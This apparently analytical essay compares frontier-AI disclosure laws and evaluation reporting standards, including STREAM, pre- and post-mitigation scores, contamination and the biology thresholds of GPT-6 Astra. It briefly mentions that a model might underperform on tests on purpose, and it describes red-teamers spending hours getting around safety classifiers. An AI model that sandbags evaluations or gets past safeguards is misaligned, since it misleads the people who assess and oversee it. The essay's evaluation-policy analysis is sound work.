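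Developers unfortunately have an incentive to promise less. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. The ban has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company lawyer will still notice that a published reason can mislead someone, and that giving no reason, which the law allows, carries much less risk.

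### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions and its requirements for the transparency report and four summaries almost word for word. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

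New York's law differs from California's in small ways that may matter later. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles the ten topics, while California requires only a description of its approach. In New York, developers send the confidential summaries of internal-use risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may also make rules, and the Act expressly lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could therefore try, without a new statute, to require developers to publish a reason for each release. California's law has no comparable clause.

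The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, set a standard for release decisions. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the bill would have barred companies from deploying models that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Companies would have had good reason to record why each release met that standard, even if they never published the record. The amended act drops the rule, so companies do not need to show under it that a release was reasonable.

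Illinois came next. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again uses the Californian template. It requires the four summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". That will make it easier to compare companies that publish scores, but it won't make a company's statement that the risk is acceptable any easier to verify.

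Illinois's duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to place the transparency reports in 2028 too, although the subsection on them gives no date and the Act as a whole takes effect a year earlier. The start date for the reports matters little to large developers, because California already requires the same report. The law firm argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them.

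The important addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, also starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reporting to verification. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. An auditor could find a company fully compliant and still think the company's determination about a model was wrong.

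Even so, the Illinois audit report could make public the reason for a particular release. The report must describe any material deviation from the requirements and include "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", and the developer must publish it with appropriate redactions. If a developer released a model without a review that its framework called for, the auditor would have to explain why. The law requires no such explanation when a developer follows its framework.

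### The federal government

No federal statute dealt specifically with disclosure by frontier developers in September 2026, according to an explainer from CNA. Under more general laws, public companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear federal duty to disclose it if nobody has been harmed yet.

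In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. Participation is voluntary because an executive order can't create new obligations unless a statute authorizes them. The order doesn't require the group to disclose how it assesses models, and the White House later said it would keep the framework secret.

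In an opinion piece, De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, concedes that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but objects that the government was already influencing releases without published criteria. She cites an export-control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a list of roughly 100 organisations with approved access, which nobody outside the process knows how to join. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

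This makes system cards harder to interpret. When a developer delays a launch or limits it to selected customers, the reason might be a test result, the company's caution or a request from the federal government. None of the state laws requires the developer to disclose the reason, and the federal government doesn't publish any part it played in the decision.

De Mooy proposes that each review end in one of a short list of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a time-limited delay, with a written rationale tied to published standards. The tests could stay classified. She points to export controls, under which the government has long published the encryption strength or processor performance that brings a product under the rules while keeping its assessment methods secret. The comparison works well for determining which models the government reviews but less well for the rationale,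 since explaining why a model is too dangerous to release may tell an attacker what it can do.

Congress has a more open alternative before it, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would require transparency reports and independent audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, then introduced this House bill to turn one part of the draft into legislative text, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says licensed verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. These assessments would go further than the Illinois audits, which will check only whether the company did what it had promised.

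A federal law could also reduce the information that state laws make public. Illinois treats a developer as complying with its Act to the extent that the developer meets a federal standard the state has designated. To qualify, the standard must match Illinois on incident reporting and audits, and must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. The conditions don't mention publication. Depending on how the state reads "substantially equivalent", a federal standard that requires confidential reports might replace the duty to publish.

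### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the penalties cover missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework. They apply only to large developers, so a start-up that omits the release date from its transparency report breaks California law but faces no penalty under California's penalty provision.

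European fines are much larger. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The fine is for breaching the Act, since the Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

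There is little enforcement to judge so far. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect by December 2026. In September, after a summer of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, CNA mentioned California's fines only as something the law allows. The FRONTIER Act would allow higher penalties in the United States, up to $1 million per violation per day.

Small fines may still have some effect, because a developer publicly sued over a misleading safety statement would lose customers and goodwill. But the fines are unlikely to clarify what a "summary" must contain unless an attorney general is willing to sue over a published summary that contains very little information.

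### Flexible duties or prescribed content

The fullest case for leaving the content to companies comes from a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026). *Trust but Verify* starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in practices that don't work, but waiting leaves society exposed. Companies also hold much of the relevant expertise. The report therefore argues that the law should trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and should give public bodies the means to check their claims. The resulting evidence can guide stricter rules later.

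The group that produced the report is unusually close to its subject. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves. They suggest that the group knows the work well, but they are also a reason to scrutinize any conclusion that lets companies design their own obligations.

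Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 unfinished. They say California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

Their argument has a weakness, because evidence can guide later policy only if someone can compare it. California's legislature seems to have agreed, since its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The resulting duties are mandatory but hardly standardised, as each developer picks its own thresholds and tests and decides how much to put in a summary. If four companies each report that they found the risk acceptable, a legislator who reads all four documents will learn little.

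Advocates of flexibility have a good argument when it comes to test methods. If a statute had required particular benchmarks in 2025, developers would now be reporting scores on tests that every leading model passes. Microsoft's defence of thresholds stated in words also applies to test methods.

But legislators can prescribe the headings of a report without prescribing the tests. They could require each report to give the scores and test conditions, the conclusion on each capability threshold, and the reason for the release. Such a rule would not need to change as new benchmarks appeared. The 1983 committee also asked for a fixed format. The EU Code includes a heading for reasons without specifying how a company must reach them.

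Prescribed headings can still produce empty text. Under "reasons for release", a company might write that the benefits outweigh the risks, and repeat the sentence for every model. Liability for misleading statements would encourage this, because vague claims are hard to prove false. An outside auditor who can read the internal record could help by comparing it with the published reason. Another risk is that companies treat the prescribed minimum as all they need to publish and shorten the longest system cards. SB 53 only encourages developers to go further than it requires.

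I think prescribed headings are worth these risks, mainly because flexible duties already permit empty text. The best evidence would be the Model Reports that companies have sent to the AI Office, which should show whether requiring a section on reasons produces real reasoning. As long as those reports stay confidential, legislators elsewhere can't learn from them.

### The duties compared

| Rule | Results | Determinations | Reason for a particular release |
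|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To the AI Office on request | No separate duty to publish | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | In detail to the AI Office; a high-level public description where necessary | To the AI Office, including whether the risk is acceptable; public only as part of the high-level description | To the AI Office only |
| California SB 53 | Public summary, which may leave out scores | Public only if the developer counts it as the result of an assessment | Not required; the framework describes the general procedure |
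| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Not required, though the state office may consider further publication duties |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | As in California, in machine-readable form | As in California | Only where the published audit explains a material deviation |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | No public disclosure required | No public disclosure required | No public disclosure required |

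## Reporting the measurements

None of the three state laws specifies how a developer should describe an individual test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, then proposed a standard for these descriptions in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and has 28 criteria in six groups.

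| Group | Criteria | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat the test bears on; scores that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of items; answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with how much agreement (three criteria for human graders, three for automated ones) |
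| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version; the safeguards switched on and any attempts to get round them; prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | For a human baseline, who took part, what they scored and under what conditions; otherwise, why there is none and what comparison replaces it |
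| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; results that would have changed it; a forecast for the next few months; the time staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

The first five groups concern results, and the last mostly concerns determinations. A report earns half a point for giving the minimum information on a criterion and a full point for also giving most or all of the rest. The information has to appear in the report itself, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere. Developers may leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

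STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it includes enough detail for readers to see how bad the test was.

### One result, written out

McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, so the invented company whose model solved 62% of 200 hacking tasks can serve as an example.

The company's report should begin with the threat, a moderately skilled attacker breaking into a defended network. It should then say that the test covers only one step of such an attack, against undefended software. It should also explain what different scores would mean, and say whether the company decided this before running the test. STREAM gives the example of a quiz on laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that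 it has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. A test that is easier than the real task is better at ruling out a capability than at establishing it. This applies to the hacking test, so a score of 20% would have been stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than 62% is that the model has it.

A sample task helps too, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. It often gives readers a better idea of how difficult the tasks are than a page of description, as long as the developer says whether the sample is typical.

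The report should then give the number of tasks and explain how the company chose and scored them. If the answers are open-ended, readers need to know who or what graded them. Some developers use a language model, which tends to favour models from its own family. STREAM therefore asks for the grader's name, its instructions and a measure of how well it agreed with human experts. The hacking test mostly avoids this problem because a program can check whether the model took control of the target, but the company still has to say how it counted the ten crashes.

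The report should then identify the version of the model that the company tested, say whether it is identical to the one on sale, and list the prompts, tools, computing limits and any extra training. These details can change a score substantially. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, in one setting and 63% in another. The difference came from the harness, the software that runs a model through a test. The harness used for the higher score had features that OpenAI designed to manage the text the model can see at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also attributes the higher score to the harness.

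Readers also need the number of attempts, which they can't infer from the score. A model that solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts. If *p* is 62% for every hacking task, the model would solve about 99% of them within five attempts. But if the model always solves 124 of the tasks and never solves the other 76, its score is 62% after one attempt and still 62% after five. A real attacker can usually try again, so the report should give the scores for both one attempt and several.

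STREAM asks for results under other conditions for a similar reason. In its illustrative table, an imaginary model averages 47.3% in the standard set-up. The average rises to 63.7% when the testers add better supporting software, raise the computing limit and keep the best of five answers.

For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 62%, this gives ± 7 points with 200 tasks and ± 17 points with 33. The formula makes the interval too narrow if the tasks resemble one another. Suppose the 200 tasks were flaws from only 20 programs, ten in each, and that results within a program had a correlation of 0.3. The test would then be about as informative as one with 54 independent tasks, and the interval would widen to ± 13 points. Running the whole test ten times averages out random variation between the model's runs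 but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A report should therefore state which kind of uncertainty its interval covers.

Readers also need something to compare a score with. Human experts usually make the best comparison, and STREAM asks how many took part, how the developer recruited them, what they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had. Bored or hurried experts score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. An earlier model is the easiest choice, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each model can look acceptable beside the last one while the absolute level of danger rises.

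Apart from the sample task, the company could report the essentials in fewer than 200 words:

> We tested whether the model can find and exploit flaws in undefended software, which is one step in an attack on a defended network. Before testing, we decided that a score below 20% would rule the capability out and that a score of 60% or more would call for further study. We ran all 200 tasks on a helpful-only version of the model now on sale, with a tool for running code and a limit of two million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. A program recorded a success when the model took control of the target. The model solved 124 tasks on one attempt (62%, 95% interval 55% to 69%) and 148 within five attempts (74%). In ten tasks it only crashed the target, and we counted these as failures. Counting them as successes raises the one-attempt score to 67%. Twelve of the flaws were public before we trained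 the model, and it solved all twelve. Without them, its one-attempt score is 59.6%. Ten security engineers, with 20 tasks each and four hours per task, solved 45% without AI.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. The developers had published these reports before STREAM existed, so the study shows what they disclosed without being asked. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, which gave them a stake in it. As precautions, two of them graded the report independently for most tests before the whole group settled disagreements, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

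The comparison counts 23 criteria, because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to one another. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. No report met any of the other seven, even in part.

The grades for individual tests were much lower, because no report combined the good practices of all three. The Claude 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For example, all three developers used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

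Copying would not have helped with the items missing from all three reports. The most notable were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that sample questions may be left out because they might help an attacker or end up in the training data of later models, and elicitation details because the methods can be commercially valuable. These reasons are understandable, but one redacted question gives away little, and a developer can show its methods to an outsider who then confirms that they were sound.

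Security is a weaker reason for leaving out what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests without saying how the results would combine into a higher rating. OpenAI had indicative thresholds but did not publish them. Some developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which is harder to specify beforehand. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can publish an indicative set of alarming results and still revise its interpretation as new information emerges.

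Some of the gaps affected what readers could conclude. The Gemini report compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. This comparison is also imperfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

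That harder version also gives a different result for o3. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question, in which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends asking for every correct option. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1, when the easier format may have been unable to show the difference. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. OpenAI named the format it had used but did not warn that the choice might matter. On another biology test, which OpenAI had made harder by removing the answer options, it did explain the change clearly.

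Anthropic's report covered a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but included no sample question. Readers couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or making plans, which are very different abilities in someone trying to make a weapon.

Three reports are too few to represent an industry. But Reed and colleagues chose these partly because they were more detailed than most, so the typical report of the time was presumably worse.

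### Reporting in 2026

The evidence for 2026 is more scattered. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives "barely any details" of an internal test of hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). The card omits even the number of questions. STREAM was not written for hallucination tests, but a developer always knows how many questions it asked, and without that number readers cannot calculate the simplest confidence interval.

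Anthropic did better on this point in November by giving the number of scenarios or vulnerabilities behind its main figures for Mythos 5.2. But Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the same release that nobody outside the company could tell what biology score would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. All three reports from 2025 lacked this information.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, including Hardy, 2026) examined published scores on a much larger scale, using a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The paper sorted these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting that a reader would need to repeat the test. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 93.9%.

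For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported on, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. Independent checks were rare, since 98.2% of all pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

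These figures aren't an assessment of system cards, because the database covers general benchmarks and much of it comes from leaderboards and testing software. The result of exactly zero for developers may partly reflect settings they published in places the database doesn't include. The disagreement between organisations is more worrying, because it suggests that a developer's score can differ noticeably from somebody else's on what looks like the same well-known benchmark.

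Reuel and colleagues built their cards to help with this. Each card shows which part of the benchmark a score comes from and which scoring rule produced it. In their example, GPT-5's reported score of 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH was for one portion of a 500-problem version. The software also flags missing settings and conflicting scores, and offers both a technical and a plain-language view. When the prompt is missing, the plain-language view reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

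*EvalCards*, a separate project with a similar name, proposes a short table that developers fill in themselves. The table lists the kinds of input and the languages that the developer tested, then each benchmark with its measure and prompting method. Perhaps its best feature is that empty cells reveal gaps that readers can easily miss in a long report. The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 63 languages and eleven benchmarks but has "N.A." in every cell for safety tests and outside risk assessments. *EvalCards* also proposes that developers name a team to answer challenges to their claims and publish its deadlines for responding.

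Neither kind of card can replace STREAM for dangerous-capability tests, because a developer could record every setting and still leave readers unsure which score would have been alarming. But a developer could put a completed table for customers at the front of a 300-page system card and the full STREAM description for specialists after it.

### Scores with and without safeguards

A helpful-only model and the released version can score very differently on the same test, so readers need both scores. The helpful-only score estimates what attackers could do if they got past the safeguards or stole the model's weights, and the released version's score estimates what they could do if they did neither. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain what each combination of the two scores implies in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*.

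| | Released version reliably refuses | Released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model shows no dangerous capability | Little risk, probably even if the developer publishes the weights | Perhaps safe to release now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| Helpful-only model shows dangerous capability | Perhaps safe to offer as an online service, if the developer protects the weights and tests for ways round the safeguards | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

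If a developer publishes only the capability score or only the refusal score, readers can't tell which column or which row of the table applies. Bowen and colleagues argue that a refusal test is useful even on a model that can't do something dangerous and so doesn't need to refuse, because the test shows whether the developer's methods will work on a later model that can.

Few developers published both scores in the reports Bowen and colleagues surveyed, which mostly concern models from 2024. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often it still refused, and reported no results with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model on their own data. Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 and did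 not say which version it tested. DeepSeek's V3 report contained no safety tests.

Bowen and colleagues also ran an experiment to show why both scores matter. They had no access to helpful-only models, so they estimated underlying knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like they came from someone trying to make a weapon. They kept the 39 requests that a safety classifier judged unsafe and used another automated grader to measure how far each model complied.

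| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge of chemistry, but GPT-4o was far more likely to share it. The experiment can't determine how much accuracy is acceptable. If 60% is too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before release, while o1 might be acceptable as an online service. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release, though GPT-4o's compliance would still be a bad sign for its successors.

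Compliance of 10–15% on 39 requests amounts to about four to six answers, too few to rank the three models that complied less often. The gap between them and GPT-4o is large enough to take seriously. Multiple-choice questions are a weak substitute for a helpful-only model, and Bowen and colleagues present the figures as an illustration, not a judgment of any of the four models.

Some companies have since improved their reporting. In 2026 Anthropic published a score for a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-6 Astra's biology scores for refusals.

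Even a helpful-only model may not show everything a model can do. Developers usually make one by training a model not to refuse, and this extra training can damage its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. When this happens, the higher score is the better guide to capability, but it is still only a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to prompt the model. A model might also underperform on purpose without its testers noticing.

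A report should also give a third measurement, the score after skilled people have tried to defeat the safeguards. Suppose the invented company's released model solves 3% of the hacking tasks when testers ask plainly, and 28% after they spend 200 hours looking for ways around its classifiers. The 3% describes what a casual user would get. An outsider judging whether to trust the classifiers would care much more about the 28%, and would want to know how long the testers spent, since a determined attacker might spend 2,000 hours.

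### Disclosing what is wrong with a test

A carefully reported score can still mislead if the test has a flaw. The most familiar flaw is contamination, where the model has already seen the questions or answers. Security benchmarks are prone to it because researchers publish the software vulnerabilities they find, and developers train models on much of the public internet. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra included a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. According to noze, the model's score fell from 100% to 39% on the rebuilt version.

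Memory may not explain the whole 61-point drop, because the new tasks may also be harder. A developer could separate the two effects by comparing the model's scores on flaws of similar difficulty from before and after its training ended. The old score is still useful because many organisations are slow to repair known flaws. A model that can exploit every old one would help a criminal even if it had memorised how. The 39% score on the new tasks is better evidence of whether the model can attack software that nobody has broken before.

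Models that can search the web may also find the answers during a test. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* describes Anthropic's disclosure about BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Anthropic found eleven problems for which the model's final answer came from benchmark materials. In nine of them, a web search had led the model to a paper. Answers had leaked through academic papers, their appendices and public code repositories. The disclosure is useful because readers can compare the number of affected problems with the size of the whole test.

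The questions themselves can also be flawed. Suppose a biology test asks which of four proteins binds to a given target, and the right answer happens to be the longest protein in most questions. A model could score well by picking the longest protein. If the developer notices this and retires the test, it should say so, explain the flaw, and state whether earlier determinations relied on the test. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the developer dropped the test because it was broken or because the result was unwelcome.

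A developer's incentive to look for contamination depends on what it is testing. Contamination makes a model look better at coding than it is, so a company selling a coding assistant has little reason to look for it. On a dangerous-capability test, contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to look for it. The invented company removed twelve tasks because their flaws were already public, and its score fell from 62% to 59.6%, just below the 60% that would have called for further study. The correction may be sound, but the company might not have searched for old flaws if the model had scored 50%.

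Flaws in a test can also lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues mention grading rules so rigid that they reject a correct answer in different units. A developer relieved by a low score might never check for such flaws. The best protection is to choose the checks before testing and run them whatever the score. The developer should then report the score with and without the affected tasks, and say which one it used for its determination.

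Developers also discover mistakes after publication. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log, which lists several revisions to the alignment section on 9 September, six days after publication. OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. That caveat would have helped readers of the first version, but anyone who returns to the card can at least see when it was added.

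Developers should also log changes to published scores. Fortune reported that OpenAI had quietly raised some of Astra's published figures around the launch. Reuel and Hardy suspected that the company might have re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation. He said scores routinely shift in the final hours before a launch, while developers are still changing the version, the harness and the grading. According to The Next Web, he proposed requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A single line with the old score, the new score and the reason would let readers judge between the two explanations.

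## Stating which capability threshold a model has reached

Capability thresholds are described in words, so a developer has to use judgement to decide whether a model's numerical test scores mean it has reached one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

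OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an indicative threshold fixed in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It gives no rule for combining scores, so a model that beats the indicative threshold on three out of four tests has not automatically reached the capability threshold.

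In biology, concluding from test scores that a model has reached the High threshold requires a long inference. The threshold concerns whether a model helps novices make known weapons. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices fail mainly at laboratory work, because they lack the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting skill that come with practice. It therefore tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments, and sets most of its indicative thresholds at the score of a good human expert. A model that scores above that level can answer written questions as well as the expert can, but the tests don't measure whether a novice could use those answers to rescue a failed experiment, or could go on to make a weapon.

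### Four biology tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold on GPT-6 Astra and published two scores for each. The raw score counts a refusal as wrong, and the refusal-adjusted score counts it as correct.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
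| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published laboratory protocols) | 108 | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs) | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra is above the line on two of the four tests using raw scores and on three using adjusted scores. OpenAI used the adjusted count when it concluded that Astra should "precautionarily be treated as High".

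Three of the four lines represent the score of a strong individual expert. The fourth uses the experts' most common answer to each question, which cancels out many individual mistakes, so it is probably a harder standard. The lines are also uncertain. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile falls between the second-highest and third-highest scores, and a different group of 12 might have moved it by several points. This uncertainty hardly matters for TroubleshootingBench, where even Astra's raw score is 12 points above the line, but it could change the conclusion in a closer case.

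Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on where the line is and which format the test takes. In spring 2025, OpenAI announced that its Safety Advisory Group had determined that o3, an earlier model, did not reach High in any field. OpenAI later used a stricter format of the virology test for Astra, with a line at 31%. According to figures that Reed and colleagues collected, o3 scored 44% in that format, well above the line. One test would not have been enough to make o3 High, and SecureBio had not yet recommended the stricter format. Still, readers could not learn from the two system cards alone that o3 would have crossed one of Astra's lines.

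### What to do with sixteen refusals

The third test in the table, which has 60 questions, is the only one whose outcome depends on how refusals are counted. If OpenAI ran each question once, its two percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. The difference is 16 questions that Astra refused or only partly answered for safety reasons. There are three ways to count them.

| Refusals count as | Score | 95% interval |
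|---|---|---|
| Failures | 38 of 60, or 63% | 51% to 74% |
| Nothing (left out) | 38 of 44, or 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Successes | 54 of 60, or 90% | 80% to 95% |

These are Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than the simpler formula when a test is short and the score is close to 0% or 100%. For a score *p* on *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

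For 54 out of 60, this formula gives 87.6% ± 7.7 points. The lower end is 79.8%, just under the 80% threshold. The simpler formula would have given 82% to 98%, entirely above the threshold.

Saying that Astra "passed" this test would therefore give readers almost no information. Its score is clearly below the threshold if refusals count as failures, but above it if they count as successes, with the threshold still just inside the margin of error. Some readers will also take "passed a biological weapons test" to mean that the model proved safe. A report should state the score, how refusals were counted, the indicative threshold, and whether the score was above or below it.

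Astra needed 48 correct answers out of 60 to reach the 80% threshold, so it would have had to answer at least 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. It got 86% of the other questions right, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16 right, for a total of 52. But the refused questions are presumably the ones that looked most dangerous, and they may be harder or easier than the rest. Astra probably has the knowledge to cross the threshold, but this is an estimate because it did not fully answer those 16 questions.

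OpenAI could replace the estimate with a measurement by running a helpful-only version of Astra on the 60 questions, which would show how many of the 16 refused questions it can answer. Under OpenAI's framework, capability tests should use a version of the model with a negligible refusal rate, but the version tested here refused 27% of the questions. OpenAI has already published scores from the helpful-only version for most of its Critical biology tests.

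If refusals count as successes, a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges a milder form of this effect in Astra, which refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the biggest jumps in Astra's scores mostly to safety training. The adjusted score is still a sensible upper limit for a cautious assessment of one model, but it is a poor way to compare models, since a company could raise it from one release to the next without the model knowing any more biology.

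SecureBio also tested Astra for OpenAI and excludes refusals from its scores, so the same card contains scores calculated under two different rules. SecureBio measured 57.8% on its virology test for a pre-release version, while excluding refusals from OpenAI's own figures would give about 60%. Excluding them assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest. Under this rule, the model scores above the line on three of OpenAI's four tests, so the count changes only if refusals are counted as failures.

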